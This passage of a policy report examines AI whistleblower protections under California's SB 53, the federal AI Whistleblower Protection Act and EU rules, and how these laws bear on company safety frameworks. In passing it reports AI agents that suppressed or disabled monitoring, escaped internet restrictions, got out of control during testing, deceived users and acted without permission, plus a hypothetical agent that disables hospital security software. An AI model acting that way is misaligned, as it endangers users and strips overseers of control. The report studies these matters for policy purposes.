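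A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate. She must have "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, but she doesn't have to be right. If her test results pointed to a serious danger and later tests found none, she would still be protected.

The developer may not punish her for the report, or adopt a rule or sign a contract that prevents her from making it. An exit agreement like OpenAI's would be unlawful to the extent that it stopped her from going to the Attorney General. The developer must also tell covered employees about these rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

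Large developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Anyone who uses it must get a monthly update on the company's investigation and response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, but the company need not show a report to an officer or director accused in it. This makes it harder for a middle manager to hide a complaint and for directors to claim later that nobody told them.

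The rules on proof favour the employee. Suppose a company dismisses a safety tester a month after she writes to the Attorney General. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision, but she doesn't have to show that it was the main reason. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. It might succeed if it had already decided to close her whole team when she wrote the letter.

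While the case continues, a judge can issue a temporary order against the company if there is reasonable cause to believe it retaliated. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. Under the state's general procedure for retaliation complaints, the Labor Commissioner can also order the company to rehire her and pay her lost wages, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024).

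The fine is small, though. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes, so any real deterrent would have to come from the employee's own lawsuit.

### Who and what SB 53 leaves out

It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI notes that the term could include anyone who works on information security, since stealing model weights can be a critical safety incident. It could also mean only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide, and an employee who wrongly assumes she is covered could lose her job without a remedy.

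Contractors have no protection under SB 53 or California's general whistleblower law, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee. The staff of outside evaluation organisations also have no protection against retaliation by the developer.

The harm threshold in SB 53 may discourage even covered employees from reporting. To be protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law, they must have reason to believe that it meets the test of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Early evidence about a new model rarely supports an estimate that precise. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. Nor would a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents over several months.

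SB 53's definition of "catastrophic" risk excludes some dangers, however large. For example, it doesn't cover the risk from a model that is good at helping criminals carry out cyberattacks, as long as people direct the attacks.

The internal channel has a weakness too. An employee may use it if she believes "in good faith" that there is a problem, but the ban on retaliation covers her only if she has "reasonable cause", which is harder to show. If she reported a sincere hunch through the correct procedure and her managers identified and punished her, she could have no claim under SB 53. The law doesn't explicitly forbid managers from trying to identify her, and that might be easy if only a dozen people can use the channel.

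LawAI also criticises the lack of confidentiality requirements for reports to the state, but this seems too harsh. SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing hotline, which must keep callers' identities confidential, according to Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101*. LawAI's complaint that families have no protection also needs qualifying, because Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) shows that an employer can't punish an employee because a relative blew the whistle under the general law. That would help a couple who both work for the same AI company, but perhaps not if they work for different ones.

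The more serious problem is that an employee could risk her career to warn an official who can do little about it. If no law has been broken, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An emergency-order power like those in the two House bills would give officials a way to respond.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

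The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first term covers only security lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, such as a server that leaves model weights exposed. A lapse counts even if nobody has stolen anything, whereas under SB 53 theft is a critical safety incident only if it causes harm.

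The bill's scope depends mostly on the term "AI violation," which covers any violation of federal law in developing or using AI and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill requires no minimum number of deaths.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank, want Congress to delete the bill's words about failing to respond "appropriately" to a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, argue that this wording would force an employee to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. No other federal whistleblower law requires this, and an employer could cite almost any response, however superficial,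 as a defence. The problem is real but perhaps smaller than they suggest, because an employee would need only a reasonable belief on both points. Deleting the words would still avoid years of litigation over what "appropriately" means.

The bill would not protect someone merely for reporting a violation of state law. An engineer who told a federal agency that her employer had broken SB 53 would be protected only if she connected the breach to a substantial danger. The bill would protect more whistleblowers if Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, because breaches of that act's duties would be violations of federal law, which the bill covers.

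#### Contracts, contractors and pay

The bill covers independent contractors and former workers as well as employees. A company could not use a contract to waive their rights or force them into private arbitration before they sought relief. The remedies include reinstatement with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for legal costs.

Sayidali and colleagues object that the ban on waivers would help people only after they had spoken, because an employee who doesn't know that her confidentiality agreement is unenforceable may stay silent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found this effect in a March 2026 report that they cite. The Securities and Exchange Commission has a rule that makes it illegal to impose such an agreement. It brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, and one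 led to an $18 million penalty. SB 53 already bans such contracts for covered employees, so the federal bill is weaker than California's law on this point.

In many cases the bill would not protect outside evaluators from the developer, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. If a nonprofit such as METR sends an evaluator to a developer that pays her nothing, the developer could cut off her access without violating the bill. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

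#### Where the federal protections stand

Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley then tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent in late September. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

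Section 113 of the June draft of the Great American AI Act included its own whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues consider a substantial step forward only "to an extent". The FRONTIER Act apparently left these protections out. Representative Obernolte cosponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so he may have seen no need to cover the same idea in both bills. But if the FRONTIER Act passed alone, employees would have more violations to report and no new federal protection for reporting them.

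### The European rules

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Each member state implements it through its own law. The directive protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, unpaid trainees and people who work for a supplier, so it would probably cover many outside evaluators.

The directive protects people who report breaches of the law rather than dangers in general. This limit matters less than it would in America, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores a danger may be breaking the law. Staff can report to national authorities or through the EU AI Office's channel, which Gitau and colleagues describe as the first in the world to specialise in AI.

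| | SB 53, for covered employees | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law; a failure to respond to a substantial danger; lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI | Breaches of the AI Act |
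| Outside recipients | Attorney General and federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | National authorities and the EU AI Office |
| Warning the public | No protection | No protection | Protected if officials fail to act in time, or if the danger is imminent |
| What the worker must show | The report contributed to the punishment | The report contributed to the punishment | She made a report and then suffered harm; the employer must justify it |

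A researcher in Paris or Dublin could benefit from these rules, but a colleague in San Francisco would probably have to rely on American law.

### One engineer under SB 53 and S. 1792

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in San Francisco is helping build an AI agent that hospitals will use to maintain their computers. She finds that the agent sometimes turns off security software to finish a task faster. She fears this could let an intruder shut down a hospital's systems and kill perhaps a dozen patients. Her manager agrees that it's a flaw and promises to look at it after the launch.

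SB 53 might not protect her. She builds products, so she may not be a covered employee. Even if she were, a dozen deaths is well below the threshold. She could argue that the same flaw exists in every hospital that uses the agent, but attacks on different hospitals might not count as a single incident.

Her case would be stronger if the company's published framework promised to test for this behaviour before any release and nobody had run the test. Ignoring the framework violates SB 53, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation. Her protection could therefore depend on the wording of the company's framework, with little regard to how dangerous the flaw is.

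S. 1792 would protect her more directly. Her job title wouldn't matter, and a danger to a dozen patients would probably be "substantial and specific". She would also need to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately, and a promise to look at the flaw after the launch would help her show that. If the manager had instead postponed the launch for two weeks to investigate, the company would have a much stronger defence.

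Suppose she tells a member of Congress and the company fires her on 1 March. S. 1792 would allow up to six years for a lawsuit, and sometimes longer, but she would have to complain to the Department of Labor first. Those complaints would follow the procedure in an aviation safety law that allows only 90 days, so she would probably have to file by 30 May. If she filed on 15 March and the department hadn't decided her case by 11 September, she could sue the company and ask for a jury.

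The amount she could recover depends on how a court treats her shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If she earned that much and was out of work for a year, double back pay would be between $480,000 and $624,000 if the court counted only her salary, and about $1.1 million if it counted everything. Even the lower range is close to a year's total pay. She would worry more about the shares she had built up over several years, which she might be able to sell only when the company allowed it.

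Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence to the bill that would make taking back a whistleblower's equity a form of illegal retaliation. This seems the easiest of their proposals to justify, since OpenAI threatened to take back Kokotajlo's equity.

If the engineer is on a work visa, she could lose her right to stay in the country along with her job. Workers on the H-1B, the most common visa for skilled staff, normally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, but she might have to wait 180 days for the Department of Labor before she could go to court. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 mentions immigration status. A temporary order under SB 53 might save her job in time, if she qualified for one. Gitau and colleagues propose that the government let whistleblowers in her position stay and work while their complaints are pending.

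### Whether insiders speak

Some AI employees have spoken out with little or no legal protection. Thirteen signed the 2024 letter. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 protects a public post like that.

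These cases show that a few people will speak anyway, but they are a poor guide to what everyone else will do. Someone who has resigned no longer has a job to lose. The researcher also warned about the technology as a whole, which he could do without revealing a company secret. Officials would learn more from a current employee who could tell them which test the company had skipped, but she has much more to fear.

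Nobody outside the state government knows how many people have used SB 53 to report concerns. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly summary of the reports the office has reviewed, without naming anyone. A low number of reports would be as hard to interpret as a low number of incidents, since it could mean either that employees had few concerns or that they were afraid to report them.

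Companies could partly clarify this by publishing their internal policies and the number of complaints they receive. The AI Whistleblower Initiative is campaigning for them to publish the policies. It also runs a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. This could help an engineer who isn't sure whether what she has seen is dangerous, which is probably more common than knowing of a clear violation.

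#### Allegations of retaliation

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company says it did not fire her over her objections and accuses her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 would probably not have covered her concerns unless they involved a violation of law, because they don't fit its definition of catastrophic risk. S. 1792 might have covered them if she reasonably believed that the product posed a substantial danger and that OpenAI was failing to deal with it.

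The other case concerns Meta and does not involve frontier models. In July 2026, Senator Grassley asked the company about a letter alleging that it had fired two people who had secretly helped a Senate inquiry into child safety. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), published by the senator's office, reports that, according to the letter, both had consistently received exemplary performance reviews. The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, anonymity did not protect them for long.

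The Meta case is relevant because Congress will probably want more help from insiders soon. Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. S. 1792 would protect people who give information to any member of Congress. SB 53 protects disclosures to a "federal authority", which LawAI warns may not include members of Congress.

#### Evidence from other industries

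Whistleblowers have helped the government uncover fraud. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, their tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the money the United States recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the subject, but it took the figures from the Department of Justice.

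This is weak evidence for S. 1792. The False Claims Act lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and gives them a share of the money recovered. The AI bill offers no reward, so it would have to work through protection alone. The figure also counts money recovered, which doesn't show how many people would have stayed silent without the law. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says Congress usually creates rewards only when it sets standards for a whole industry. Some AI employees could already qualify for rewards from the Securities and Exchange Commission if their company misled investors, which may matter more once OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public.

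The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, is a closer comparison because its whistleblower section relies on protection. The section worked poorly at first. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of a publicly traded company. Some of the other dismissed complaints may have been weak. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries' employees in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also covered contractors' employees.

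The Sarbanes-Oxley cases suggest that unclear coverage can defeat many claims. California could repeat that problem by leaving its group of covered employees undefined, and Congress could repeat it with outside evaluators. The cases don't show how many people a clear law would persuade to speak. Researchers could study that by comparing how often similar staff raised concerns before and after a law took effect, or by surveying contractors and employees who do the same work at the same company, since SB 53 covers only the employees.

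### Trade secrets, mistaken alarms and grudges

AI companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since a single document about how a company trained a model could save a competitor months of work. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that legislators must weigh this interest against the value of disclosure, but argues that SB 53 does too little for whistleblowers.

California's general whistleblower law, as printed in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), has an exception for trade secrets. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, so a company can't use a secrecy policy to stop a covered employee from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. The employee still can't give the same information to a competitor or a newspaper. S. 1792 would protect only "lawful" acts of providing information, so someone who broke into a colleague's account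 to get evidence would run a large risk of losing protection.

A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who wants to report a danger that breaks no law may not have that immunity. Congress could extend it to cover such reports in S. 1792, which would help both the engineer and the official who needs to see her evidence.

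Secrecy is a much stronger objection to protecting public disclosures. Gitau and colleagues would protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed, or who reasonably believes that they will fail or that the danger is serious and imminent. They argue that this could be an alternative to heavier regulation. But publicly warning of a security flaw also helps criminals find it, and an employee who distrusts officials may be too quick to decide that reporting to them is pointless. A narrower rule could protect public warnings only after official channels have had a fixed time to respond, except when there is immediate danger to life.

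Employees will sometimes mistake a harmless failure for a dangerous one, because the behavior of frontier models is hard even for specialists to interpret and a tester may see only part of the evidence. A mistaken report usually wastes only some staff time, since it doesn't stop a model or delay a release by itself. Officials would still have to investigate and make their own findings before issuing an emergency order. If the law protected only correct reports, employees would wait until they were certain, and by then the model might already be on sale.

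Protection under either law does not depend on why an employee made a report. Someone who resents her manager can still be right about a skipped test, and she may be more willing than her colleagues to report it. The harder case is an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work and files a complaint to protect herself. SB 53 lets the company dismiss her if it can prove that it would have done so anyway, and a temporary court order can't prevent discipline for unrelated conduct. If her manager had recorded the poor work before she complained, the company would have a good defence.

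Gitau and colleagues propose strengthening S. 1792 by having courts presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise, as California's general law already does. This would make such cases harder for companies to defend, and they might hesitate to dismiss anyone who had complained in the past three months. The presumption would help an engineer who was fired a week after reporting, but an employer could avoid it by waiting until day 91.

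Employers also worry about the cost of lawsuits. *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth, describes critics' warning that awards of lawyers' fees would encourage employees to sue rather than settle. California's legislature allowed the awards anyway in 2020. Even a weak claim can cost a small developer a lot to defend. But S. 1792 offers no reward, which removes one motive for inventing a complaint, and an employee who invented one would risk her reputation in an industry with only a few large employers.

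Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, sees little in S. 1792 for the industry to exploit. In Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, he says that "at most" the bill "doesn't go far enough". Compared with the shutdown and incident-reporting duties, whistleblower protection places little burden on a company that treats its staff fairly. The company doesn't have to build a control or file a report with the government, although a large developer in California must run the internal channel and answer the people who use it.

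## What the laws do to company safety frameworks

SB 53 makes a company's safety rules legally binding but leaves most of their content to the company. An engineer who reports a skipped test under the law therefore needs a rule, written by her employer, that required the test. The FRONTIER Act would add federal minimum requirements and outside checks. Supporters think legal force makes companies' promises reliable, while critics think it gives companies a reason to promise less.

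### How SB 53 makes a company's own rules binding

The text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A company breaks the law if it ignores the rules it publishes or keeps its rules secret, however good they are. A company with weak rules can comply if its framework covers the ten topics the law lists. The legislature's findings call for "standardized" reporting, but each company sets its own thresholds, so two frameworks can use the same words for very different levels of danger.

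Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release each new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer has to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in the system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a model.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so it could cover an interview or a blog post. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A chief executive could expose her company to a penalty by saying that every model had passed a test when her staff had told her one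 hadn't. An honest report of a result that later proved wrong because of a software bug would probably be exempt.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

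Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency, so a defence contract could override part of a framework.

### What changes inside the company

Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether each new model can evade monitoring. A launch is planned for Friday, but the test needs another two weeks. Before 2026, managers could have released the model and finished the test later, at the risk of some embarrassment. Now the head of testing can tell them that releasing it early would break the law. The managers can delay the launch or change the framework.

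California's law makes it too easy for a company to change its framework. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to publish them before the change takes effect. It could drop a test on Thursday, launch a model on Friday and publish its justification almost a month later. Its transparency report would still have to summarise the assessments it did make, and couldn't imply that it had run the dropped test. California could close most of this gap by preventing any weaker version from taking effect until the company has published it.

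SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews test results when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The company can let its chief executive, a committee or a product manager make that decision. The law doesn't require a named executive to sign the framework or certify that the company followed it. Directors must see employees' complaints every quarter, but they aren't entitled under the law to the test results or a list of departures from the framework.

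OpenAI has an extra obligation to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. The requirement comes from a binding agreement that California attorney general Rob Bonta signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO.

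The framework must also cover how the company responds to critical safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, has separate parts on detecting an incident, investigating it and reporting it to outsiders, followed by a section on who is responsible for managing risk. In September, OpenAI staff on duty were still unsure whether to stop a training run that had got past the company's internet restrictions, so having a written procedure had evidently not settled the question for them.

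Frameworks must also cover internal use of models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit cites OpenAI's October report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53 requires a large developer to have a plan for this risk and to follow it. A company that follows its plan may not have violated the framework duty, even if the model evades its monitors.

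### What four developers have promised

The wording of a company's commitments matters more once the state can enforce them. This table compares four company frameworks and gives the date of each version, because companies revise them often.

| Framework | When the company would hold back | Who decides | Whom it tells | How staff can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | If the risk is serious and it has a significant lead over competitors | Chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | The public, through regular risk reports | Anonymous report to the responsible scaling officer |
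| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | If a model reaches a "Critical" capability before the company has specified adequate safeguards | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | The public, in documents released with models | Through the company's policy on raising concerns |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Before a wide release, until it has an adequate safety case | Internal governance bodies | Government authorities, in some cases of serious unmitigated risk | No separate procedure in the framework |
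| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | If keeping a system running would materially raise the chance of a catastrophe | Designated "risk owners" | Law enforcement and other agencies, if a threat is imminent | By taking imminent threats to government agencies |

OpenAI's framework has the firmest language on stopping development. At the Critical level, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards that level needs. Work can then resume, and in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after rating it Critical for cyber risk. Google DeepMind makes a much softer promise to inform governments, saying only that it will "aim to share" information. It would be much easier for a prosecutor to prove that a company hadn't halted development than that it hadn't aimed to share information.

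None of the four documents lets an objecting employee stop a release. She can raise her concern with someone more senior, but the decision to launch stands unless that person changes it.

### Federal minimums, auditors and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would keep California's basic design but add minimum requirements for frameworks. Under the U.S. House text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set these requirements and would review them every year.

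The bill's list of topics is close to California's, with one important omission. A company would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, but not how it manages the risk once that use begins. The list also refers to reviewing "such mitigation" without any earlier item on applying safeguards, which looks like a drafting mistake. The Under Secretary could cover both points by regulation, but it would be safer for Representative Trahan to add them to her rewrite. Lau and colleagues say the rewrite will include new disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

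Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor and the company could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would see unredacted records, though the company could insist that she read them on its premises and could restrict note-taking. Her report would have to cover:

- whether the company has "substantially complied" with its framework;
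- any material departures, with the company's reasons;
- whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the authority to carry it out.

The lead auditor would sign the report. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It would have to keep the full version for as long as it deployed a frontier model and for five years afterward.

This audit would catch the skipped test in the Friday example, but not the absence of a test that the framework never promised. On its own, it would give companies a reason to promise little. The bill would partly correct this by also requiring the very largest developers to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for internal use. The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so the company would have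 less chance to get the findings toned down first.

The bill, however, treats safeguards as good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $2 billion. If its expected benefits are $20 billion, it passes, even if the company refused to pay for a $10 million safeguard that could halve the risk. A better test would ask whether each further safeguard is worth its cost. Nobody can estimate these probabilities with much confidence, so a verifier would also have a lot of room to reach the answer its client wanted.

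A related worry is whether verifiers would be independent. Commerce could license only organisations independent of the AI industry, but their customers would be about five companies. The bill does give verifiers a reason to be strict, because they could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the Government Accountability Office would also report on the verifiers' independence each year.

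Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than Congress could rewrite a law. It also wants the government to have more ways of making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The duty to hire a verifier could be slow to take effect, because it would begin a year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client. If no organisation met the standard, the duty would never start.

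The federal bill's rule on false statements is weaker than California's. It covers only false statements that a developer "knowingly" makes in a model's transparency report, so it would not cover a misleading claim in a speech or in the framework itself. The bill's enforcement is stronger, because a company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, a court could order it to comply, and state attorneys general who opted in could sue.

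Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defends the tiers by arguing that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, sees support for outside audits among both large developers and safety advocates.

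Illinois will require independent audits from 1 January 2028 unless federal law displaces its statute. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in March 2027, developers would have until March 2028 to hire their first auditors under it. Until one of these duties begins, SB 53 relies on the state, employees and outside groups to notice when a company has ignored its framework.

### The first alleged breaches

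An outside group was the first to accuse OpenAI of breaking its new framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that the company had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control.

Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports that OpenAI's framework calls for each new model to be assessed in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each category should receive a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards. The article also reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argues that companies are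 free to set their own rules but must then follow them.

OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says it publishes its results in system cards and safety frameworks, and that it assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis of its approach. This is a reasonable answer on cyber risk, where Astra's published rating of Critical is at least as informative as a tier would be. The answer is weaker on loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of that risk, so OpenAI may have had no equivalent result to publish.

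Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI assigned the tiers, and the legal question depends partly on that. If it assigned them but left them out of its system cards, the issue is whether the cards contained the summaries that SB 53 requires. If it never assigned them, it may have failed to comply with its own framework. One violation for each of the three releases would carry a maximum total penalty of $3 million. As of early December 2026, there was no public official finding that any developer had broken its framework.

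California has since sued OpenAI, but the reported claims rest on older law. Bonta's office had been monitoring the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta alleged that OpenAI had "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing dangerous models without enough safeguards and monitoring, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports.

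California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and for violating the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also calls the company's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

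The older law offers Bonta remedies that SB 53's framework provisions don't. He is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, which could matter far more to a company of its size than a few million dollars in penalties. The older law's penalties are smaller than SB 53's. It allows only $2,500 per violation, so he would need 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53.

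The suit also complicates the claim that SB 53 discourages safety promises. A company that made misleading promises to Californians risked a lawsuit before SB 53 existed. SB 53 adds to that risk, mainly by making it easier to tell what the company promised and whether it kept those promises.

### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

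SB 53 had taken effect less than eight weeks earlier, so the timing fits the theory that companies become more cautious about promises when the law can enforce them. A promise to pause is an obvious one to drop, because it is hard to keep and easy for a prosecutor to understand. If a company dropped a promise in order to avoid liability, it would be unlikely to say so.

But competition is the better-supported explanation. Anthropic had supported SB 53, and a $1 million penalty is tiny compared with the cost of pausing. Both companies cited competition when they weakened their commitments, and OpenAI did so in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law. Its Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

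Anthropic's new policy also added commitments to publish risk reports and a roadmap for safety work. The company therefore moved from promising to stop under certain conditions toward promising to tell people about the risks, which is a loss for anyone who was relying on the pause. SB 53 favours promises of disclosure, since it specifies what companies must disclose and lets them decide when they would stop.

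OpenAI keeps two documents. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Frontier Governance Framework* as an account of how its practices align with legal requirements, and says the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A cautious lawyer would recommend this arrangement, because it lets the company argue that only the first document is legally binding. That argument might fail, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework seems to meet that definition too.

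Yet the document OpenAI wrote for the law includes the loss-of-control category that, according to the Midas Project, its main framework lacks. The EU code of practice, which the document also addresses, names the same four risks. Legal rules therefore seem to have led OpenAI to promise something it hadn't promised before. The dispute over the missing tiers may now tempt OpenAI to remove that promise. If it does, SB 53 will require it to publish the change and a justification. Those would be much better evidence than the timing of Anthropic's revision.

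OpenAI tightened its monitoring and response rules after the Hugging Face breach, despite the legal risk of making new commitments. It would be hard to credit SB 53 for that. In August, OpenAI asked California to add a monitoring duty to SB 53 and proposed protections against models getting around a developer's internal security. Engadget called the request a surprising reversal. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* more carefully calls it a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom never mentioned SB 53 by name.

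OpenAI could have bound itself without a new law by adding the monitoring duty to its own framework, because SB 53 would have made that duty enforceable. An amendment would also bind its competitors, which suggests that the company is more worried about taking on the duty alone than about being legally bound. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had taken a similar position in June, proposing a federal framework built on the states' frontier laws.

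#### Safety cases and the shelved model

In September OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case for training new models, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the training is safe enough to go ahead. Under an ordinary framework, a company might continue unless a test crosses a threshold, whereas a safety case requires it to show why it should continue, and a missing test counts against it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks it would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried it out fully.

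If OpenAI writes its proposed safety cases into its published framework, California could treat skipping one as a violation. While they remain in a blog post, the state could act only if OpenAI misled people about them.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month, after tests found that it deceived users more than its predecessor did and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Nothing public suggests that a legal duty determined the outcome. Sam Altman described it as a normal product decision about a model that would not have been good for users, and a company has commercial reasons not to sell a model that lies about its work.

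Researchers could test this better by comparing successive versions of each framework. They could count how many specific commitments became vague, and check whether companies weakened the documents covered by SB 53 more than their other public promises. If companies weakened both equally, competition would be a more likely explanation than the law.

### The White House accord beside the statutes

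On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the accord was described as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles", and that the companies would voluntarily follow "robust internal controls".

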